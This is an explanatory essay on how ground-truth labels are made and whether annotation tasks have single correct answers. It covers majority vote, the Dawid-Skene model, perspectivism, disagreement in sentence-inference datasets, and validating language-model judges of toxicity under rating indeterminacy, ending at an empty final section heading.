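# Whether a labelling task has a correct answer, and whose perspectives should ground it

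## What a ground-truth label is and how one is made

In machine learning, ground truth is the set of labels that developers treat as correct when they train or test a model. A label is the category, score or choice that a person or a model assigns to an example, such as "spam" for an email or "toxic" for an online comment. During training, an algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels on many examples. During testing, developers measure how well the model's outputs match the labels on examples held back from training. When people make both sets of labels in the same way, a flaw in their method can affect both, and testing may not reveal it.

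Most labels have come from people, called annotators, or raters when the label is a score or a judgement of quality. Developers usually have several annotators label each example, then combine the answers into a single gold label. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, point out that nobody would need annotators if the ground truth for every example were available. The gold label stands in for a true value that may be unknown, contested or nonexistent.

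When annotators disagree, one of them may have made a mistake, or the task may have no single correct answer. Developers then have to decide whose answer the model should learn, and whether everyone's answer should count equally.

### One comment and five annotators

*A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans* (Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a post that three annotators labelled toxic and two labelled not toxic. In it, a Wikipedia user begins a reply to another with "Quiet, you", then says that it does not matter whether the other person is a troll, because "your edits are trolling, are uncivil, and are ridiculous". The post comes from a collection of Wikipedia comments that Jigsaw, a Google unit, released for a competition in detecting toxicity.

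Harvey and colleagues find four stages in most annotation projects: designing the task; recruiting annotators and collecting labels; assessing quality; and improving the labels and deciding which to keep. Task design starts with a definition. Pachinger and colleagues told annotators that an insult has "the recognisable goal of disparaging the addressee or the object of reference", and they counted any insult or any incitement to hate or violence as toxic. An edit could be an "object of reference", so the definition favours the label "toxic" here, though a reader could easily miss that.

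An earlier project on Wikipedia comments shows how much freedom designers have at this stage. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) tried several wordings of a question about whether a comment contained a personal attack or harassment. They tested these on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. This is a reasonable way to find a clear question, but the clearest question may not reflect Wikipedia's own policy on personal attacks.

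Then someone has to do the labelling. The five people who judged the troll comment came from a group of master's students in data science, most of them aged 19 to 26 and most from Eastern Europe, who each labelled about 200 comments for course credit. Wulczyn and colleagues hired workers through Crowdflower, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers first took a ten-question test, which excluded anyone who scored below 70%, roughly the worst 2%. After that, one in ten questions was a test question. The researchers devised the test themselves, so their view of what counts as an attack shaped the data before the real labelling began.

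Aggregation turns the votes into a gold label. The most common rule, majority vote, picks the most frequent label, which makes the troll comment toxic. Pachinger and colleagues instead used an asymmetric rule because they wanted to respect minorities who perceive toxicity. They labelled a post toxic if the vote was three to two for "toxic", but if it was two to three, they discarded the post rather than label it harmless. If one of the three students who voted "toxic" had voted the other way, they would have dropped the troll comment from the aggregated dataset.

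Researchers must also choose how to combine the annotators' labels into a training target. With ten labels per comment, Wulczyn and colleagues trained some classifiers on the majority label alone and others on the share of annotators behind each label. A comment that seven of ten people called an attack became a plain "attack" in the first case and a target of 0.7 in the second. The troll comment, with three votes of five, would become either 1 or 0.6. The first kind of classifier estimates the probability that most annotators would call a comment an attack, and the second estimates the fraction who would. In all four designs they tried, classifiers trained on shares were slightly better even at predicting the majority label.

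To test the classifier, the same team had 8,000 comments labelled 20 times each, treated the pooled judgement of ten annotators as the truth, and measured how well other annotators and the classifier could predict it. They measured this as the chance that a comment the ten called an attack would receive a higher score than one they did not, with ties counting half. A single annotator reached 88.5%, three annotators together 95.5%, and the classifier 97.2%. So the classifier was good at predicting what ten Crowdflower workers would think. The researchers then ran it on Wikipedia's 63 million comments and estimated that fewer than a fifth of personal attacks led to a warning or a block within a week. They acknowledged that they knew little about their 4,053 annotators, and they listed "who defines the truth for the property in question?" among their open problems.

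Other people can come to use classifiers of this general kind as measuring instruments. Publishers and platforms used Jigsaw's toxicity scorer, Perspective, for years. Its last day is December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) treat the closure as a lesson about measurement infrastructure in language research and in the evaluation of language models.

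### Majority vote and a hidden truth

Majority vote gives every annotator the same influence, whatever their skill, so it can be less accurate than the best annotator alone. Suppose three people answer yes-or-no questions, one correctly 90% of the time and the other two 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. Their majority is right about 79% of the time.

With an answer key, a developer could measure each person's accuracy and weight their votes accordingly. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate accuracy without an answer key. They were working on medical records, where the people who compile a patient's record make errors and the patient's "true" response is not available for comparison.

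In their model every item *i* has one true category, *z*ᵢ, which nobody observes. Category *k* occurs at some rate π*ₖ*, its prevalence. Each annotator *j* has a table of probabilities θ, where θ*ⱼ*(*k*, *l*) is the chance that *j* answers *l* when the truth is *k*. If annotator *j* gave item *i* the label *y*ᵢ*ⱼ*, Bayes' rule yields

P(*z*ᵢ = *k*, given the labels) ∝ π*ₖ* × ∏*ⱼ* θ*ⱼ*(*k*, *y*ᵢ*ⱼ*).

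The probabilities multiply because annotators are assumed to answer independently of one another once the true label is fixed. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies this as the key assumption.

The simplest version gives each annotator one accuracy for all categories. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) notes that this is called the one-coin model in the literature. Suppose the three annotators above, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, answer yes, no and no.

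- If the truth is yes, the probability of these answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144.
- If the truth is no, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.
- With even prior odds, the odds of yes are 0.144 / 0.036 = 4. The first annotator contributes a factor of 9 (0.9 / 0.1) and each of the others a factor of 2/3 (0.4 / 0.6), and 9 × (2/3)² = 4.
- Odds of 4 to 1 mean a probability of 0.8.

Although the majority answered no, yes is four times as likely as no under the model. Six weaker annotators would all have to answer no to outweigh the strong one.

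In practice, the annotators' accuracies are unknown, so Dawid and Skene estimated them with expectation-maximisation (EM). The method can start by treating the vote shares as a provisional truth and scoring each annotator against them. It then uses those scores to recalculate the probable true label of every item, rescores the annotators, and repeats until the figures settle. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), applied the model to crowdsourced judgements about which sense a word has in a sentence. The model gave confident labels for most instances, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. It also discounts people who click at random, because their answers carry no information about the item.

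Yet the procedure never checks its results against the truth. Suppose five annotators label 100 comments and all agree on 80. The other 20 attack someone's edits, as the troll comment does. Each time, the same three people answer "toxic" and the same two answer "not toxic", because those two don't consider contempt for a person's work an insult to the person. If EM starts from the majority labels, the three begin with an accuracy of 1 and the two with an accuracy of 0.8. If the perfect scores are lowered to 0.99 to avoid dividing by zero, and the prior odds are even, the odds that a disputed comment is "really" toxic are 99³ × (1/4)², or about 60,000 to 1.

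The model has turned a three-to-two vote into near certainty. It gives the two dissenters an error rate of 20%, which measures only how often they differed from the other three. The calculation would give the same result if their reading of "insult" were the right one. Their dissent also breaks the model's independence assumption, because they always depart from the majority together, for a shared reason that the model has no term for.

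Something similar happens with real data. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, ran the model on DICES, a pair of datasets in which large groups of people rated chatbot conversations as safe or unsafe. The model assigned more than 99% probability to one answer for 92% of the items in the first dataset and 98% in the second. These results depended on its estimate that raters recognise a safe conversation only 50% to 61% of the time. Kohli argues that the model treated legitimate disagreement as incompetence. The evidence doesn't fully support this interpretation, as Kohli partly concedes. The comparison used the raw votes as its reference, so it shows that the model's labels differ from the votes, but not which are closer to the truth. If every conversation really is safe or unsafe, which would need a separate argument, the model may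 have correctly inferred the answers from unreliable votes.

### Agreement and validity

Because they can't check labels against the truth, most teams measure how well annotators agree, often with a statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Wulczyn and colleagues obtained 0.45, and Pachinger and colleagues obtained 0.57. A value of 0.57 is typical of work on toxicity but below the 0.667 that Krippendorff recommends for even tentative conclusions.

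Agreement between annotators is evidence that their labels are consistent, but not that the labels are valid, meaning that they capture the concept the task is about. In an extreme case from Passonneau and Carpenter, two annotators who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question agree 100% of the time. Ordinary annotators can also agree on wrong answers if they misread the instructions in the same way. Conversely, accurate annotators can have low agreement scores when one category dominates. If 95% of comments are harmless and two people independently judge harmless and harmful comments alike with 90% accuracy, they will agree on 82% of the comments. They would agree on about 76% by chance alone, so their chance-corrected score is only about 0.25.

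A team can also raise agreement by removing disagreement from the data. Pachinger and colleagues report that alpha rose from 0.57 to 0.64 when they dropped their most divided posts. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) warns against mistaking such "manufactured consensus" for quality. Its claim that high agreement *requires* eliminating divergent annotators or labels goes too far, because clearer instructions can also raise agreement, but readers can't tell from the statistic alone which method was used.

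Harvey and colleagues propose treating annotation as measurement. This means defining a concept, building an instrument to measure it, applying the instrument, and then checking whether the results are repeatable and correct. They reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. Most of those who had managed projects aimed for high agreement. Several acknowledged that agreement did not imply correctness, but pursued it because outsiders expected to see it. From this material, Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of labelling problems. The third column below applies them to the troll comment.

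| Source | What goes wrong | How it might arise here | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator does not follow the instructions | A tired student skims the comment and clicks "not toxic" | Retrain, give feedback or filter annotators |
| Ambiguity | The instructions do not settle the answer | Annotators cannot tell whether an insult may target edits | Improve the instructions or the categories |
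| Impossibility | The example lacks the information needed | The earlier exchange, which might show friendly teasing, is missing | Reprocess or filter the data |
| Subjectivity | The answer depends on values, beliefs or opinions | Two careful readers differ on how much scorn is too much | Improve the instructions or the categories |
| Annotator identity | The label comes from outside the intended population | A language model answers where the project wanted human reactions | Filter annotators |

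These distinctions can affect whether workers are paid. Harvey and colleagues cite research on annotation managers who treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of workers, although disagreement on that scale was more likely caused by ambiguous instructions or items that were impossible to label.

Their remedy for subjectivity, stricter instructions, is more debatable. Such instructions can bring two careful readers to the same label by telling them which standard to apply, but the standard may not be a good one. Pachinger and colleagues chose to let judgements vary. They examined 60 posts with a three-to-two split and found that it was subjective whether 41 of them were insults, and that 12, including the troll comment, had a target that was not human. They thought the answer was clear in around ten, so some of the dissent was error, which is hard to separate from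 real variation by counting votes.

### The perspectivist turn

In recent years, a growing number of researchers have stopped treating disagreement between annotators as noise. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects that standard practice assumes a ground truth and neglects genuine variation, which can arise because the task is subjective or because several answers are plausible. The alternative, perspectivism, keeps annotators' differing labels as information.

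*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (preprint by Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021; revised version published under the same title by Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) distinguishes weak from strong perspectivism. Weak perspectivism gathers many people's judgements but reduces them to one label per item, by discussion or some form of vote. Strong perspectivism keeps all the labels through training or testing. By this division, a vote weighted by each annotator's estimated reliability is weak perspectivism. The Dawid-Skene model is also weak, in effect, when a team keeps only the most probable label for each item. Training on the share of votes each label received is closer to strong perspectivism.

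The proposal applies to more than matters of taste. Basile and colleagues regard pure objectivity and pure subjectivity as idealised ends of one spectrum, and they include medical diagnosis in their argument. The survey *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) also reports systematic disagreement on tasks that seem objective. Keeping every label means paying more annotators and using learning methods that can handle several labels at once. It also makes models harder to test, because there is no simple accuracy score without a single answer key.

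Developers can adopt strong perspectivism, and so preserve all the labels, without believing that all of them are right. Some might preserve them because they think several readings are legitimate, while others who believe in a single truth might build the same dataset because disagreement among annotators is useful evidence of how uncertain that truth is.

Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that there is often no ground truth, either because the task is underspecified or because reasonable people who fully understand it still disagree. They find that perspectivist work does not always take a stand on whether the task has a correct answer, whose perspectives form the basis for that answer, and whether those perspectives count equally. Majority vote counts them equally by default, since every annotator gets one vote, but whether that is defensible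 is disputed. Fleisig and colleagues ask whose perspectives to use on the condition that a correct answer exists. The question seems at least as pressing if none does, because somebody's view will still shape the model's output.

The first question has at least five possible answers, and a vote of three to two is compatible with each of them.

- The label may report an independent fact, which holds whatever annotators think. Whether the troll comment contains the word "uncivil" is a fact of this sort.
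- A rule may stipulate the answer. If a forum defines insults so as to exclude criticism of edits, the comment is no insult under that rule, and another forum can define the word differently without making a mistake.
- The label may report a fact about people's responses. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, use a definition of toxic language as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Whether people would leave is something an investigator could find out, once the definition specifies which people.
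- Several labels may be correct, in which case the item is indeterminate. A painting of a bird, in an example from Fleisig and colleagues, can reasonably carry the label "painting" or "bird", but "cat" would still be wrong.
- No label may be correct. "Toxic" would then express an attitude towards the comment or record a decision about what to do with it, and people could call the label sincere or unfair, but not true.

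## Sentence inference: disagreement on a task once thought objective

In natural language inference (NLI), an annotator reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" if the premise leaves it undecided. For example, "Three dogs on a sidewalk" entails that there is more than one dog. Researchers have long used the task to test whether models understand language, usually assuming that each pair has one correct label. Annotators don't have to judge what is rude or harmful, so their disagreements are harder to attribute to differences in values.

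### What the question leaves open

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the SNLI dataset, gives the example of the premise "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and the hypothesis "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean". An annotator could label the pair a contradiction by assuming that both sentences describe the same event, or neutral by assuming that they may describe different ones.

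- "Contradiction" assumes that both sentences describe the same event. A boat that went down in the Pacific did not go down in the Atlantic.
- "Neutral" assumes that they may describe different events. One boat's sinking in the Pacific is no evidence about another boat in the Atlantic.
- "Entailment" would require a sinking in the Pacific to guarantee one in the Atlantic, which it does on neither reading.

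Annotators can't choose between the first two labels until someone decides whether the sentences describe the same event. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) expected this to be a serious problem for their dataset, MNLI, because rules about shared events are hard to explain to untrained people, but after some trial and error and discussion with annotators, they arrived at prompts that produced high agreement.

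The question also leaves open how strong an inference has to be. In formal logic, a premise entails a hypothesis only if the hypothesis is true in every possible situation where the premise is. NLI researchers have mostly used a looser definition from 2006, which requires only that a typical reader would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. Suppose the premise says that a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, and the hypothesis says that she is listening to music. The logical standard makes the label neutral, since she might be listening to a lecture or to nothing, but entailment is at least arguable under the looser one. Some linguists wanted a more exact definition, while others replied that the task should feel natural to untrained people. Most dataset builders took the second view and gave only light instructions, so annotators had to supply part of the standard themselves.

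### What happened when researchers collected more labels

If disagreement were only noise, more labels should reveal a single answer. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) tested this on 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets. Fifty people rated each pair by moving a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true". After the researchers removed unreliable raters and unusable answers, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

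If everyone aims at one true value and misses by a random amount, the ratings form a single cluster around it. A harder pair widens the cluster but does not produce a second one. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested for this by holding back ten ratings for each pair, fitting a single bell curve and a mixture of curves to the rest, and comparing how well each predicted the ten. In 20% of pairs, the mixture had a second cluster with a weight above 0.2, and where the two models differed, the mixture usually predicted the unseen ratings better. People split, for instance, over whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. Most pairs, however, had a single consensus.

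In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MNLI. They chose pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had backed the majority label. In the resulting dataset, ChaosNLI, the new majority label differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. Those pairs make up only about 4% and 5% of the full evaluation sets, and a sample chosen for low agreement can't show how common such disagreement is in general.

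Some splits disappeared with the new annotators. The original annotators had voted three to two for entailment on the woman with headphones, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral. Other splits persisted, including one over a pair in which a person is gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute attached. The hypothesis is that the person "is falling to safety with the parachute", and 50 people chose entailment while 50 chose neutral. Presumably those who chose entailment took a parachute descent to be a descent to safety, while those who chose neutral allowed that the person might be gliding for fun or might crash.

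Carelessness can't plausibly explain an even split. Nie and colleagues screened their annotators with easy pairs, on which average accuracy settled at about 92%. If the parachute pair had one right answer and each of 100 people independently missed it 8% of the time, the expected vote would be 92 to 8, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 votes. A 50–50 split would be more than 15 standard deviations away. The splits also recurred in a second, separate crowd, which labelled 200 pairs from each dataset. The distance between the two crowds' vote shares, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, averaged 0.06 for SNLI and 0.07 for MNLI. Guessing equal shares for all three labels would have given distances of 0.38 and 0.30.

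Repetition doesn't rule out a shared mistake, and words such as "no" and "most" are a plausible source of one. "No dogs bark" entails that no puppies bark, but not that no animals bark, and a reader who loses track of which way the entailment runs will get such pairs wrong. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, checked whether hypotheses with words of this kind divided ChaosNLI's annotators more than others. They did, slightly, but the classification explained only 3% to 4% of the variation in how much annotators disagreed. In a subset with written explanations, annotators also cited logical conflict about as often whether or not the hypothesis contained such words. Mistakes about negation and quantity are therefore unlikely to explain most of the splits, though other shared mistakes might.

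### Telling error from real variation

Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, list ten sources of disagreement under three headings: uncertain sentence meaning, underspecified guidelines and annotator behaviour. A label alone doesn't show which source caused a disagreement, so Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, examined annotators' written reasons. Sometimes two people gave the same reason, that the premise does not mention something, but one chose neutral and the other contradiction. They understood the sentences the same way but disagreed about what to conclude from the omission. Annotators also had stable labelling habits. In one group of four who labelled the same pairs, one person chose neutral almost 60% of the time and another 44%.

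Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, used annotators' explanations to find labelling errors. Three computational linguistics students and one of the paper's authors labelled 500 of the MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI. They could give a pair more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, each annotator judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, made sense, without being told who wrote it. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation for it.

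In one example, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5.

| Label | Explanation | Writer's later verdict | Verdict of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | $5 for a piece of newspaper | Rejected | All rejected it |
| Neutral (two annotators) | The premise gives no maximum price | Both accepted their own | All accepted both |
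| Contradiction | The premise mentions 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | Rejected | Two accepted it, one rejected it |

The method counted both entailment and contradiction as errors. The argument for contradiction is mistaken, since a low minimum price doesn't set a maximum, but two other trained annotators accepted it. If the annotator who wrote it had also stood by it, the method would have counted the label as legitimate variation. The method assumes that people recognise their own mistakes once they have seen the alternatives, so it misses mistakes that they defend. It can also discard a sound label because the annotator explained it badly or gave in to the others.

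The procedure reduced 878 distinct labels to 749, about 15% fewer, and left an average of 1.5 labels per pair. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50, but it can rise whenever a team discards dissenting labels. The remaining variation is more informative, because annotators stood by those labels when they reconsidered them. A label's unpopularity was a poor guide to error. When labels were ranked by how few people in ChaosNLI's crowd had chosen them, only 35 of the top 100 were errors by this definition. With rankings based on the other three annotators' judgements, 47 were errors.

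Explanations are expensive: each annotator spent about 41 hours on the two rounds. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, instead try to separate error from variation using only the labels and a record of which group each annotator belongs to. Where the Dawid-Skene model has one true label per item, NUTMEG has one per item for each group. It assumes that annotators give their own group's label unless they are "spamming", a term that here covers any departure from that label, deliberate or not. If annotator *j* belongs to group *k*, the probability of answer *l* on item *i* is

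P(answer = *l*) = θ*ⱼ* × [1 if *l* is group *k*'s true label for *i*, otherwise 0] + (1 − θ*ⱼ*) × ξ*ⱼ*(*l*),

where θ*ⱼ* is how often *j* answers properly and ξ*ⱼ* describes *j*'s answers the rest of the time. If three annotators from one group regularly answer yes and two from another answer no, the model can infer a different truth for each group.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group that sometimes held different opinions. Its estimates of each annotator's reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true figures, compared with 0.58 for a similar model that assumes a single truth. Smaller groups need more labels. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover its opinions with 92% accuracy, but at 10% even 15 labels per item were too few. On real ratings grouped by demographics,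 training on NUTMEG's labels improved predictions of politeness judgements but made no significant difference for offensiveness.

NUTMEG was not tested on NLI, where demographic groups may be the wrong groups to use. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement, reports that demographics do not consistently explain how people label NLI pairs. If men and women each split evenly over the parachute, NUTMEG would still estimate one true answer for each group, and would have to treat about half of each group's answers as spam. Groups based on how people reason might work better. Even then, a "true label for the group" would be an estimate of what its members think, and they could all be wrong.

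In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) ask whether a task behaves as though it had one correct answer or many. They divide the variation in labels into four parts.

- The item part covers pairs that are hard or ambiguous for everyone.
- The annotator part covers a person's stable tendencies, such as strictness.
- The trial part covers changes in the same person's answers from one occasion to another, for example through tiredness.
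- The relational part covers stable differences in how particular people interpret items, which shows up when some annotators regularly accept one another's labels and others don't.

They applied this to the VariErr judgements with the model

log-odds that judge *k* accepts annotator *i*'s label for item *j* = α + labeller*ᵢ* + judge*ₖ* + item*ⱼ* + pair*ᵢₖ*.

An item term that varied far more than the others would favour a single shared truth, while labeller and pair terms that varied far more than the item term would favour individual truths. The estimated variances fit neither pattern. They were 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairs and 0.02 for labellers. The trial term came from a separate model of departures from the consensus label, where its variance was 0.05, compared with 0.55 for items and 0.09 for annotators.

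Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the data better, but the evidence for this is thin. Judges can differ in leniency while sharing one standard of correctness, as examiners with the same answer key do. The 16 pairs also include each annotator judging their own work, so some of the pair variance may come from people favouring their own explanations. And four annotators are too few to estimate such variances precisely. Chew and colleagues accept that their test can't prove that several truths exist, since two people may agree regularly because they share a bad shortcut, such as counting the words the sentences have in common.

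### From disagreement to "no correct answer"

Persistent disagreement shows that there is no correct answer only if competent people would agree on the correct answer when one exists. The preprint example counts against this assumption, because two trained annotators accepted a plain mistake after reading the correct explanation. Philosophers discuss a similar argument about morality, where it is less obvious that clearer instructions could resolve the disagreement.

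The premise also fails when people answer different questions. For the boat pair, contradiction is correct if the instructions say to assume that both sentences describe the same event, and neutral is correct if they say not to assume this. The disagreement shows that the original question has no unique answer, though adding either instruction gives it one.

The label also depends on how strong the inference must be. The parachute pair is neutral by the logical standard, because the person could crash. By the looser standard, the label should report what a typical reader would infer. When readers split 50–50, no inference is typical, so the most accurate description is the split itself. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, and Nie and colleagues, recommend testing how well models predict that split. This makes sense for a model meant to anticipate how people will understand a sentence, but someone checking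 whether a summary follows from a medical report needs the stricter standard, however many readers would draw the looser inference.

One experiment seems to contradict this diagnosis. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed raters two words, two sentences containing them, or a sentence with a full paragraph as the premise. If people disagreed because they were filling in missing details, more context should have reduced the disagreement, but the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts are more tiring, which could explain the wider spread, but ratings also separated into distinct clusters more for sentences and paragraphs than for words. However, extra text helps only if it supplies the missing assumption. A paragraph about shipping in the Pacific may not make clear whether the next sentence is about the same boat, and it doesn't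 specify how strong an inference must be.

Better instructions can't resolve every disagreement, because the logical standard takes the meanings of words as fixed and so doesn't settle whether a gentle swat is still a swat. If competent speakers who understand the task differ over that, both entailment and neutral may be reasonable, and the item is indeterminate. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (Jayaweera and Dorr, 2025) proposes treating disagreement in NLI as a sign of coexisting interpretations. This fits the swat and boat examples, but not every minority label. In another VariErr pair, the premise states that little effort was made to convert local people in Asia despite the Jesuit presence there, and the hypothesis is that the Jesuits' presence helped to convert them. All four annotators chose contradiction. One also chose entailment, with an explanation about a speaker who "does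 not understand", though neither sentence mentions a speaker. All four, including the person who wrote it, later rejected that explanation. A dataset can keep two labels for a pair like the one about boats and still mark the third label as wrong.

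## Automated toxicity judges: when yes and no are both reasonable

Weber-Genzel and colleagues let their annotators give a pair of sentences two labels, but most labelling tasks allow only one. That restriction can mislead developers who use human labels to check an automated judge, which is a language model that does the work of human raters. The judge receives a text, often written by another model, with instructions and a list of options, and returns a rating such as "toxic" or "not toxic". Judges are cheaper and faster than people, so developers use them to filter content and to estimate how often a chatbot produces harmful text.

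Before relying on a judge, developers usually test it on a small set of items whose gold labels come from a majority vote, and count how often it gives the same answer. If they have several judges, they pick the one with the most matches. This method assumes that every item has one correct rating and that the majority has found it.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which a rater may consider more than one answer reasonable. The troll comment from Wikipedia could be one such item. Without a detailed definition of "toxic", the same rater might accept both "yes", because the comment is contemptuous, and "no", because it targets someone's edits.

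### Forced choice and response sets

Raters must pick one option in a forced-choice task, but in a response-set task they pick every option that could reasonably apply. A yes-or-no question has three possible response sets: only yes, only no, and both. Forced choice therefore loses information whenever a rater would have answered "both".

To avoid the loss, developers can add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever yes and no both seem reasonable, which records the indeterminacy. Or they can tell raters how to resolve it, for example by stating that contempt for a person's edits counts as toxic. The rule then stipulates one answer, much as an instruction about shared events does for the sentences about the sinking boats.

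An earlier version of the paper, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, gives a formula for how forced-choice votes arise:

observed votes = **F** × (**E** × views).

- The views are the shares of raters who, on careful reflection, would accept only yes, only no, or both.
- **E** stands for error. It contains the probability that a rater reports each response set, given the one they would settle on if they were careful.
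- **F** stands for forced choice. It contains the probability that a rater picks each option, given the response set they have in mind.

Suppose 30% of raters accept only yes, 30% accept only no, 40% accept both, and nobody makes an error. If those who accept both pick yes nine times in ten, yes gets 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 66% of the votes. If they pick no nine times in ten, yes gets 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 34%. The majority verdict is reversed even though the raters hold the same views in both cases.

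Error would change the figures again. If a tenth of the people who accept both answers overlook the case for yes, 36% of raters report both and 34% report only no. Yes then gets 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.36 = 62.4% in the first case. Those people have made a mistake, because they would have accepted yes if they had been more careful, whereas someone who sees the case for both answers and picks no has not.

The votes alone don't show which answers raters accept. A 66% vote for yes would also result if 66% of raters accepted only yes and 34% only no, or if everyone accepted both and picked yes about two times in three. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without rater error, forced-choice votes are enough to recover raters' views only if the task is fully specified. A yes-or-no task without a "maybe" option has more unknown quantities than the votes can determine.

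This matters for choosing a judge because, when yes and no are both reasonable, two judges can choose between them in different ways. The table adapts an example from Guerdan and colleagues. The judges' percentages are shares of repeated runs on one comment.

| | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Both | Pick when both seem reasonable | Forced-choice share for "toxic" | Share that accepts "toxic" at all |
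|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 40% | 50% | 10% | "Not toxic" | 40% | 50% |
| Judge A | 0% | 60% | 40% | "Toxic" | 40% | 40% |
| Judge B | 40% | 50% | 10% | "Toxic" | 50% | 50% |

Judge A matches the raters' forced-choice votes exactly, while judge B is off by ten percentage points. But judge B's response sets are identical to the raters', and judge A never gives "toxic" as the only reasonable answer. If a platform removes comments when at least half of raters accept "toxic" as reasonable, it would remove this comment based on the human response sets or judge B's, but keep it based on judge A's. Standard validation would therefore favour judge A, even though it leads to the wrong decision under the platform's rule.

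### How much worse the chosen judges were

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks. One task was rating toxicity in Civil Comments, a public dataset. Three were versions of sentence inference, including SNLI and MNLI, and seven concerned the quality of summaries or conversational replies, such as their fluency or factual consistency.

The researchers ran the models repeatedly on each item, with both forced-choice and response-set instructions. They selected the best judge by each of several measures of agreement with people. Some measures, such as the proportion of matches or Krippendorff's alpha, compare majority answers, while others compare the full vote shares. The researchers recommend a measure that compares the share of people who accept each option with the share of the judge's runs that accept it, and averages the squared differences.

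Next, they tested the selected judges on two tasks. One was content filtering, where a good judge leads to the same decisions to allow or suppress a text as human response sets would. The other was estimating prevalence, the proportion of texts with a property such as toxicity. Judges selected by standard forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. The earlier version reported a gap of 34% from a smaller study of toxicity alone, with five models.

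These are the largest gaps, and standard validation didn't always lead to a bad choice of judge. In the earlier version's results for SNLI, the judge that agreed best with people on Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected measure, also gave the best prevalence estimates. But for the fluency of summaries, one measure based on vote shares favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated proportion of fluent summaries. Both models are now old, but a newer judge could have the same problem, because a more capable model can still resolve a two-sided question differently from people.

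The evidence about the models is stronger than that about people. The models answered in both formats, so the researchers could estimate how often a model that picked the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. For fluency, the estimates ranged from 10% to 53%. But the existing datasets contained only forced choices from people, so the researchers simulated the human response sets. They assumed that a certain proportion of people who had picked the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one, and repeated the analysis with proportions across the range they had found among the models. They also assumed that nobody who had picked the positive answer would have accepted the negative one, which excludes the 66% case above.

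The experiments therefore show that standard validation can lead to a poor choice of judge if people's habits differ from the models' in this way, but not how often they do. For toxicity, the researchers also deliberately sampled comments on which people had disagreed, so those results are weak evidence about ordinary comments, most of which may be clear. Their formula also gives all raters the same habits for a given item, though Hong and colleagues found that annotators' labelling habits differ. Asking a group of people to rate the same comments in both formats would fill the main gap fairly cheaply.

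### The alternative annotator test

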